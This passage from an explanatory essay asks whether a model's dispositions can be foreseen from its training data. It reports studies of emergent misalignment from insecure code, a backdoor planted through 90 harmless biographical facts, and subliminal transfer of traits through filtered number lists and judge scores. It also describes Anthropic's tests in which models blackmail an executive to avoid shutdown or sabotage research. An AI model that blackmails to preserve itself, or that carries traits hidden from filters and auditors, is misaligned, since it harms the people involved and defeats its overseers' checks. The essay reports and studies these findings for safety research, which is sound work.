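The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time and the teachers 83.3 percent. Changing the method moved the student's rate by up to 14 points, while changing the prompts moved it by 32 to 43, even though the math set was more than six times as large. The cleanest comparison of methods is between supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, because in on-policy distillation the student produces different text. Askin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and reported the best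 run, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary by chance.

In a further experiment with another model, Qwen3-14B, two students trained by off-policy distillation on the same prompts and answers about medical tutoring, but with different teachers. One teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring, and the other had learned to write harmful summaries about sports. On four kinds of request, the first teacher's student gave misaligned answers 52.8 percent of the time, and the second teacher's student did so 12.8 percent of the time. A datasheet listing every prompt and answer would have been identical for both students. A defender of the data-and-context account could fairly reply that the teacher's probabilities are data too, and that a complete record would include them. But that record would contain a long list of probabilities for each token, which nobody could read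 for signs of bad medical tutoring.

The effect of fine-tuning data can also depend on what the model learned earlier. Askin and colleagues pretrained small models on an artificial language in which each task had two acceptable answers, and arbitrarily labeled one of them misaligned. They raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, then fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers in one narrow area. On the hardest task, the misalignment that spread to other areas roughly doubled, from about 7 to 15 percent. On the easiest, it stayed between 15 and 18 percent. Predicting how a fine-tuning set affects a hard task would therefore also require knowing about the pretraining data.

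### Betker's claim that the model is its dataset

Some people who train models have come to the opposite view. In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, Betker (2023) wrote after almost a year at OpenAI that he was struck by how similar his many training runs were. He argued that, with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point. Image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. Betker concluded that a model's behavior does not depend on its architecture, settings or optimizer: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

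The post gives no measurements, but theory gives a good reason to expect something like this. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text it learns from. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) points out that models that matched those probabilities perfectly would all be identical. It also cites a stronger claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that models of all kinds, including those trained on images and on text, are converging on the same internal representation of the world.

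The largest public set of repeated pretraining runs supports Betker in several respects. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size and the same 300 billion tokens for all 50 runs. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where training had briefly gone wrong. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read grammar, sentiment and topic from the models' activations, and found that these representations were similar across seeds.

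Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. They found values of about 0.5. If two models would match by chance on a quarter of four-option questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Two models can therefore have nearly equal scores but get different questions wrong.

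Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of models from the same collection that were trained with different random seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions became more alike because all of them were predicting common words. The predictions then diverged sharply as the models learned to use context, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike across seeds again, while the smallest ended up about as different as they had started. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning.

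Betker's condition that a model have enough weights and training time therefore matters, and the trend with size supports him. He may well be nearly right about large models on inputs that resemble the training data. But his evidence consists of ordinary outputs, and a perfect match to the training data does not constrain what a model does on inputs that never occur there. Qin and colleagues' 50 networks all fit their question examples perfectly, and some of them then followed opposite rules. Betker could answer that a corpus drawn from the whole web covers nearly all situations, which is reasonable for everyday questions but less so for an agent with new tools and a task nobody has written about. Nobody has tested that answer at the scale of commercial models, because pretraining one dozens of times would be extremely expensive.

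### Which dispositions survive retraining

Broad abilities and habits that the data reinforce constantly, such as the use of common words, vary little between pretraining runs. Some failures are just as stable, including the BERT copies' trouble with passives. The dispositions that vary are mostly those for which two rules fit the data about equally well and the prior does not strongly favor either. A disposition can be the same in every run and still be hard to predict, because its stability may come from the learner's bias rather than from anything visible in the examples. For example, none of Qin and colleagues' seeds learned the correct rule from the question examples alone, although every example fit it.

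Emergent misalignment looks fairly stable across changes in training method so far. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each step changes the weights. They looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference. The small gaps between runs shrank as they added test questions. But they trained only a small set of added weights, so a more drastic change of method might have a larger effect.

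Different harmful datasets can also produce similar rates of misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets.

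Smaller tendencies are hard to measure reliably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed, and found that scores varied about twice as much as the usual error margin of 3.4 points would suggest. A developer comparing single runs could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of new data. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but attributed them to small and unreliable tests rather than to real differences in bias.

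So the hiring assistant's gap might be much the same in every model trained on the company's records, or it might be partly due to chance in one training run. To find out, the company could fine-tune a few dozen copies with different random seeds and test each on the auditor's thousand pairs of applications. It could not repeat the pretraining, so it would still not know how much of the gap came from the particular model it had bought.

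## Can a person who reads the data foresee what a model will learn?

Training a few dozen copies of the hiring assistant would show how stable its gap is, but only after the company had paid for the training. Supporters of documentation hope that a person reading the data will notice and fix problems before then. Two experiments published in *Nature* in 2026 show where such a reader would struggle. In one, any competent programmer could have found the flaw in the data, but hardly anyone foresaw how the model would change. In the other, the data included lists of numbers in which neither people nor software could find anything wrong.

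### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for code without mentioning security, and the assistant replies, without comment or explanation, with code that contains a security vulnerability. The code in one reply copies a file as the user asked but also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

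On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as Betley and colleagues expected. They also asked it eight ordinary questions that didn't call for code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this misbehavior outside of coding emergent misalignment.

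The misalignment is mostly in the model's written answers to questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. They warn that these tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. They also describe the harmful behavior as diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike that of the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the level.

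A security expert who read the 6,000 tasks would have found them full of vulnerabilities and correctly predicted that a model trained on them would write insecure code. The expert would not have predicted that the model would also suggest hiring a hitman.

### The same code on request

To find out which feature of the data mattered, Betley and colleagues trained several models for comparison. They trained one on similar tasks with secure code, and it did not become misaligned. They trained another to comply with harmful requests, and it did so without showing the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

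The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that users asked for vulnerable code, for example to use in teaching. A model fine-tuned on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned either.

The vulnerabilities therefore cannot explain the effect by themselves, because they were the same in both datasets. The datasets differed in what the replies implied about the assistant. Someone who hides a vulnerability in an unsuspecting user's code is harming that user, but would be helping if they supplied the same code for a security lesson. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from the intent the replies seem to express as well as their content.

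This result partly supports the data-and-context account, because the users' requests are part of the data and anyone with the full dataset could see the difference. But a datasheet that reported the share of answers with vulnerabilities would show the same figure for both datasets. To notice the danger, whoever wrote it would have had to ask what sort of assistant would give such answers, which is not a usual question about a dataset's composition.

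### Why hardly anyone expected it

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a survey of experts, conducted before emergent misalignment was first published, showed that the result was highly unexpected. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behavior.

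The experts' surprise shows only what people understood about fine-tuning at the time. A developer who found thousands of quietly sabotaged answers in a dataset today would have good reason to expect misalignment well beyond coding, but would still find it difficult to predict how much. The same supplement reports almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o-mini and only very low levels in GPT-3.5, compared with 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for GPT-4.1. These differences depended on the model, so a person who had only the dataset could not have predicted them.

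Bayes' rule helps explain what the experts missed. The coding tasks fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "treat users badly". Since every example is about code, none of them separates the two rules, and which one the model learns depends on its prior. The narrow rule seems obvious to a human reader because it describes exactly what the examples share. Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that models favor the broad rule. Li, Dai and colleagues summarize the argument in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) as the claim that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, the reader of the data is wrong to assume that the model shares a human's sense of which rule is simpler. The model's behavior falls between the two rules, since even GPT-4.1 answered about half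 of the questions acceptably.

This preference for the broad rule does not depend on post-training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. Because it answered everything with code, they placed their questions inside a programming task. This model also gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The preference may therefore come from pretraining text, in which a person who sabotages a colleague's work is seldom kind in other ways. If so, the cause would still be data, but data in the pretraining corpus rather than in the file of coding tasks.

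### How much depends on the form of the data

Li and colleagues object to describing emergent misalignment as mysterious. They fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and tested them on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each question was to the average training prompt. The closer the question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant question always got a less harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterward.

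This finding makes emergent misalignment more orderly than it first appeared, but it does not let a person foresee the harm from a datasheet alone. Li and colleagues measured distance by running the model on the data, and they used the fine-tuned models to learn how distance related to harm. A human reader could still apply the general lesson that questions resembling the training data are the most dangerous. Betley and colleagues had seen the same pattern in GPT-4o models trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers more often when told to answer in a coding format.

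Li and colleagues also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into small programs that return the same advice, and insecure code into recommendations to use that code. These changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. A summary such as "incorrect medical information" would fit both versions of the medical data.

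Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the model adopting a malicious persona. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI work, cited by Betley and colleagues, that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to coding. Li and colleagues reply that a general change of persona should affect all questions, near or far from the training data. When they instructed models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, one of the four models, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction, almost the same as the −0.65 after fine-tuning. The experiment is evidence against one persona explaining every case, but a persona could still be part of the explanation.

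Details that most readers would ignore can also affect what a model learns. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Most of this apparent effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

The measured size of the effect also depends on which model scores the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post, tested a released model that had been trained on risky financial advice and had a published misalignment rate of about 21.5 percent. On newly generated answers, one scoring model gave a rate of 9.85 percent, and two others gave 5.75 and 0.5 percent for the same answers. Comparisons within one experiment, such as the one between GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning,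 are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Another limit is that most of these datasets are artificial. Betley and colleagues note that nearly all the studies used data written at least partly by language models. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers written by people, and it also became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherent answers. They also found that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the effect. A company whose programmers make ordinary mistakes is therefore in less danger than the original experiment might suggest.

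### Ninety harmless facts

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, includes a case in which no single training example contains anything wrong, whereas every example in the insecure code dataset does. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Owain Evans about his team's research, the team added 90 biographical facts that were all true of Adolf Hitler to a model's training data. The facts covered such things as a favorite soup or composer, and none was political. After training, the model began to identify as Hitler.

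Qureshi writes that the training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. This is surely true of an audit that examines one example at a time, since each is harmless on its own. But a historian who read all 90 facts together and asked whom they described might well have recognized the person. Such a search would be hopeless in a corpus of trillions of tokens, where countless combinations of facts point to somebody.

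The reader would also need to know what the model had learned earlier, which the file does not contain. The model can connect the soup with Hitler only because it had already learned about him. A model pretrained on text that never mentioned Hitler might have learned from the same file only that somebody liked soup.

### Numbers from a model that likes owls

Historical knowledge would not help a reader foresee what a model will learn from the data in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers, and it produced sequences such as "285, 574, 384". A program discarded every response that contained anything but numbers in the right format, which removed between 23 and 38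 percent of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without any instruction about owls.

Before the training, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time, and afterward more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers saw similar shifts for other animals and trees. Numbers from a model that had not been told to love anything did not have this effect, so the cause was not simply training on numbers. This is a case of subliminal learning, with the owl-loving model as teacher and the copy as student.

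Cloud and colleagues then tested whether numbers could pass on a more worrying trait, misalignment. Betley and colleagues had already shown that they could, but their teacher had been told to be evil, and its numbers often included 666 and 911, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Cloud and colleagues instead used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed every response containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10 percent of the neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

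To test a more common kind of training data than random numbers, Cloud and colleagues had the same misaligned teacher solve grade school math problems and explain its reasoning. They kept only solutions with the correct answer, then had another model remove any that seemed even slightly misaligned. The two steps discarded 56 percent of the teacher's solutions. A person reading the rest would have found correct arithmetic, but about 8 percent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, and some of them recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity.

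Cloud and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the filters missed a subtle hint. The number data used only 16 characters, none of them letters, which leaves little room for a hint about owls. People who inspected the most frequent responses found no sign of the trait, and a language model asked to identify it did no better than chance. When the researchers put the same examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change.

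The best evidence that the numbers had no hidden meaning comes from experiments in which the teacher and student were different models. Any capable student should have been able to pick up such a meaning, but preferences did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B in either direction. Among the OpenAI models, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, those two began from the same weights, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano did not. Whether a list of numbers is harmful can therefore depend on which model is trained on it.

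### Why imitation brings the student closer to its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this must happen under certain conditions. In the simplest version of the argument, teacher and student begin with the same weights. The teacher's weights then change by a small amount ε in a direction d, for example because a developer has trained it to prefer owls. Let f₀(x) be the original model's output for an input x, and f_T(x) the teacher's. Let J(x) be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Then:

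f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ε J(x)d

The student now takes one step toward imitating the teacher's outputs. If training penalizes the square of the difference between their outputs, the student's weights move in this direction:

s = average of J(x)ᵀ[f_T(x) − f₀(x)] ≈ ε × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

The product s · d is positive if the two changes point partly the same way, negative if they point partly in opposite ways, and zero if they are at right angles. Here it is:

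s · d ≈ ε × average of |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student cannot move against the teacher's change. This holds for any inputs x, whether they are questions about owls, lists of numbers or random noise. The square is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates. In every other case, a small enough step makes the student better at whatever the teacher's training rewarded. The published proof also covers the measure of error developers normally use for language models.

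A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Suppose that its liking for owls is u + v, its output on number problems is 2u − v, and both weights start at 0. A developer raises the teacher's liking for owls to 0.2 by setting both weights to 0.1, which also changes its number output to 0.1. The student trains only on that number output. The smallest weight change that makes the student produce 0.1 as well sets u to 0.04 and v to −0.02. Its liking for owls is then 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

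If the student is a different model, whose number output is v − 2u, training it to match the same 0.1 would change u to −0.04 and v to 0.02, and its liking for owls would fall to −0.02. Training on the numbers passes on the teacher's liking for owls only if owls and numbers are connected in the student in the same way as in the teacher.

The proof guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size, which could be too small to notice. It also assumes that the student takes one small training step toward the teacher's full outputs, whereas in the experiments the student took many steps and learned from a filtered sample of the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that exactly when subliminal learning occurs in practice remains an open question.

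The idea was also tested outside language. A small network was trained to recognize handwritten digits and given extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. A second network, the student, began with the same starting weights as the first and learned to imitate only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student became good at recognizing digits without having trained on any images of them.

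### How the trait gets across

By late 2026, several teams had examined how language models pass on traits through training data. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, so that making a number more likely also makes its animal more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without the entangled numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that transfer depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare places where teacher models with different traits would write different things. For example, a teacher model that favors owls might continue a sequence with 4 where one that favors cats would write 7. Leaving these tokens out of the training removed most of the effect. No reader could pick them out by eye, because each is an ordinary digit that stands out only when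 compared with what another model would have written.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how such digits could change a student's preferences. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior in a particular way. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect on a teacher as adding one steering vector. They calculated this vector by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral instruction from its average under the cat instruction. They also found that, as the student trained, the shift in its activations pointed more and more in the same direction as the teacher's vector.

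To check that the vector caused the transfer, the researchers removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher generated its numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in an already trained student removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all.

Their account also helps to predict which traits will spread. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the animal's vector to an untrained student and measured how much more often the student named that animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, four of the vectors had no effect, and students trained on numbers did not acquire those four preferences either. A developer could therefore assess some of the risk in advance, but only with access to the model and a particular trait in mind, not from the numbers alone.

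It is less clear how often subliminal learning happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's own weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The rank sets the number of added weights. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table of weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

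Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen's usual standing instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. They then tested it with the same instruction, with none, and with one that called it ChatGPT. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. The trained models did so at these rates:

| Instruction during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
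|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The preference was strong only at intermediate ranks and with the familiar instruction. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found no subliminal learning of preferences when they trained all the weights of three language models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect less consistent in models that anyone can download, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all.

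These results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile, but they don't justify dismissing it as an artifact of LoRA. Even if the effect depended on LoRA, it would still affect many models, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune them. The digit-recognizing network also learned subliminally without LoRA. Outsiders can't tell whether the results with GPT models depend on LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

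The traits in these experiments are also simple, which Nature Asia's press release about the study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), lists as one of its limits. A fondness for owls is much less complicated than a plan to deceive evaluators, and nobody has shown that such a plan could pass through a list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that the usual tests cannot show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only a tendency to mention them. The student may not acquire exactly the same trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested preferences for 30 colors, students of a teacher that liked one color often became fonder of similar ones.

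### What a record of origins would catch

Most advice on cleaning data tells developers to inspect it and remove whatever is harmful. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an early summary of the work, suggests that filtering may be unable to prevent this kind of transmission even in principle, because the signal lies in subtle statistical patterns rather than explicit content. A more detailed description of the content would not help either, since a datasheet could truthfully describe the misaligned teacher's numbers as 10,000 sequences of integers with no personal information, offensive material or known errors.

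A provenance record would do much better, because the danger comes from the model that wrote the data. For those numbers, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content | What the next developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code | The data may carry misalignment |
| Starting point of that model | GPT-4.1 | Students that start from GPT-4.1 are at risk, and perhaps those that start from GPT-4o |
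| Task | Continue a list of numbers | Nothing worrying |
| Filtering | Format check and 34 banned numbers | The filter dealt only with visible signs |

The first two entries together are enough to warn of the risk, without anyone reading the numbers. Cloud and colleagues accordingly recommend that safety evaluations examine where models and data come from as well as how models behave. This is a success for the data-and-context account, whose supporters asked for provenance long before anyone knew of subliminal learning. They wanted it mainly to protect consent, licenses and the people in the data. It is also useful when a disposition passes from one model to another without appearing in the text, a risk that the learned-computation account would lead one to expect.

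The developer could not tell from the record which trait to worry about. In this example the teacher's history reveals the trait, but a developer may not know that a teacher has a bad trait, particularly if the teacher behaves well whenever somebody tests it. Cloud and colleagues are especially concerned about such models, and about teachers that have learned to cheat on their tasks and then write innocent-looking solutions that other models learn from. The developer could still use the record as a reason to test the teacher more thoroughly or to choose one with different starting weights.

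It would also issue warnings very often. Companies routinely train models on text from their own earlier models, and corpora such as the K2 Team's contain a lot of software-generated text. The subliminal learning experiments fine-tuned models on a single teacher's output, so they do not show that a trait would survive in a huge mixture from many sources. Until somebody tests this, a warning that covers most of a corpus gives its developer little guidance.

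Outsiders would also have trouble finding out which models share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues learned from an interview that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do. The names would not have been a reliable guide, since GPT-4.1 mini sounds closer to GPT-4.1 than GPT-4o does but has different starting weights.

Different starting weights may not fully prevent subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. In the experiment on digits, a student with different starting weights could learn subliminally, though less well, if it had first been trained to imitate the teacher's original outputs. Developers often train one model to imitate another, so this could happen unintentionally.

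A useful record of a dataset's origins would have to name the models that chose the examples as well as those that wrote them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model with a trait scores existing examples but writes none, and the researchers keep the ones that best fit its preferences. People could have written every word of such a dataset, and a student model could still acquire a bias from it.

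A model that grades a student's work during reinforcement learning can also pass on a hidden preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden preference gave each answer a single score. The preference reached the student through the scores. The researchers did not detect any transfer when the judge had the same preference but was based on another model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes attempts to use software to find hidden signals of this kind in training text, but here the judge gave the student only scores. A complete training log would contain those scores and the student's own answers.

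## Do bad aims come from the text a model reads or from the rewards it gets?

The judge in that last experiment passed on its preference without showing the student any text. A harmful tendency in a model could therefore come from the text it learned from or the scores it received. Anthropic has published a detailed attempt to determine which source was responsible in the case of blackmail.

### The blackmail tests

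When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety report described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to try to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail. According to Anthropic, the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any.

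Anthropic also tested 16 leading models from several companies in similar scenarios that year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known one. An AI system monitors email at a fictional company, and the emails show that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

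The researchers gave the models a goal, a threat to that goal and the material for blackmail, so these figures do not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic says it has not seen the behavior in actual deployment.

The prompt also supplied part of the aim. In one version, it gave the model the goal of serving American interests. A typical model that chose blackmail reasoned that it could not serve those interests after being shut down. It acknowledged that using the affair might count as blackmail, but went ahead because the stakes were high. The source of the goal is therefore less puzzling than the model's use of blackmail to pursue it.

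The similar rates across companies suggest a common cause. All of these models learned from huge amounts of web text, while each company chose its own rewards. But the companies also use similar post-training methods, so the comparison can't show whether the text or the rewards are the cause.

### Why Anthropic suspects pretraining

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary from May 2026, gives two main hypotheses. Post-training may have accidentally rewarded the behavior, or the behavior may have come from pretraining and post-training did not do enough to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second is largely responsible. The longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), divides the first hypothesis in two. The cause could be the training meant to make the model helpful and harmless, or the training meant to make it more capable.

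At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training consisted of conversations with a user. In the blackmail test, the model instead reads email and acts through software tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training hardly covers a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In their account, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it in the way its pretraining text makes likely.

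Several experiments support this view. In one, Anthropic ran a small version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-class model. The rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off early in the run. If this training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. One would expect a slight fall if the tendency was already there and the training was too narrow to remove it.

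Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. They take this as a sign that the model behaves worse when it detaches from the character that safety training gave it. The result suggests that training had tied some of the good conduct to a name. It is weaker evidence about where the bad conduct came from, since the model could have learned it in pretraining or in another part of post-training.

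In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues continued training four versions of a Haiku-class model with reinforcement learning. Three of the four had received extra alignment training beforehand. All four became better aligned, including the one without the extra training. The researchers conclude that neither form of the first hypothesis explains the blackmail.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because its reinforcement learning used only tasks that target harmlessness. It is good evidence that Anthropic's harmlessness training did not cause the blackmail, but weak evidence about the rewards for coding and other skilled work, where a model might learn to get results by any available means. To test those rewards, Anthropic would need to measure blackmail before and after training on the tasks meant to increase capability. Kutasov and colleagues also write that they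 do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

Anthropic first tried to fix the misbehavior by generating tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. It trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The researchers then measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

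| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Answers that resist similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Answers that resist and also discuss ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The assistant resisted every temptation in both sets, so the difference between 15 and 3 percent is hard to explain from a datasheet that reports only what the assistant did. To get the better answers, the researchers added an instruction that encouraged the model to reflect on its values, then deleted the instruction before training. Such a datasheet also would not distinguish insecure code that users had asked for from insecure code they had not.

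The last row of the table is more surprising. In that dataset, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so it never has to choose whether to do something harmful itself. Yet these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. Their quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

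Training a model on near copies of a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. That is an improvement, but Lynch and colleagues have since described four other kinds of failure in frontier models, including assisting fraud and sabotaging code.

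Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining by training it on documents that discuss Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. In one experiment, a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories was written to resemble the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers gave the characters good psychological habits, such as keeping calm and setting boundaries, but they don't know whether this was necessary or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

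### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic publicly attributed the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). In its technical post, the company was more cautious, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

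The experiments give good reason to think that Anthropic's safety training left a tendency in place, and some reason to think that the tendency came from pretraining, but they do not show that it came from stories about AI. Pretraining text also contains thrillers, court reports and accounts of office politics in which people threaten each other to keep their jobs. To find out whether stories about AI were responsible, researchers would have to remove them and retrain the model, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do.

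The fact that stories about a well-behaved AI reduced blackmail doesn't show that the text the model had read caused it. Such stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

The Next Web finds the explanation plausible but doubts that it is complete, because long conversations and hostile prompts can also lead well-trained models to misbehave. It also argues that it would be no comfort if the model was only playing a part, since Kyle would receive the same threat whether the wish to survive was real or imitated. This is correct for a disposition as defined earlier, because a stable tendency to blackmail people is dangerous even if the model learned it from novels.

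### An experiment that changed the pretraining text

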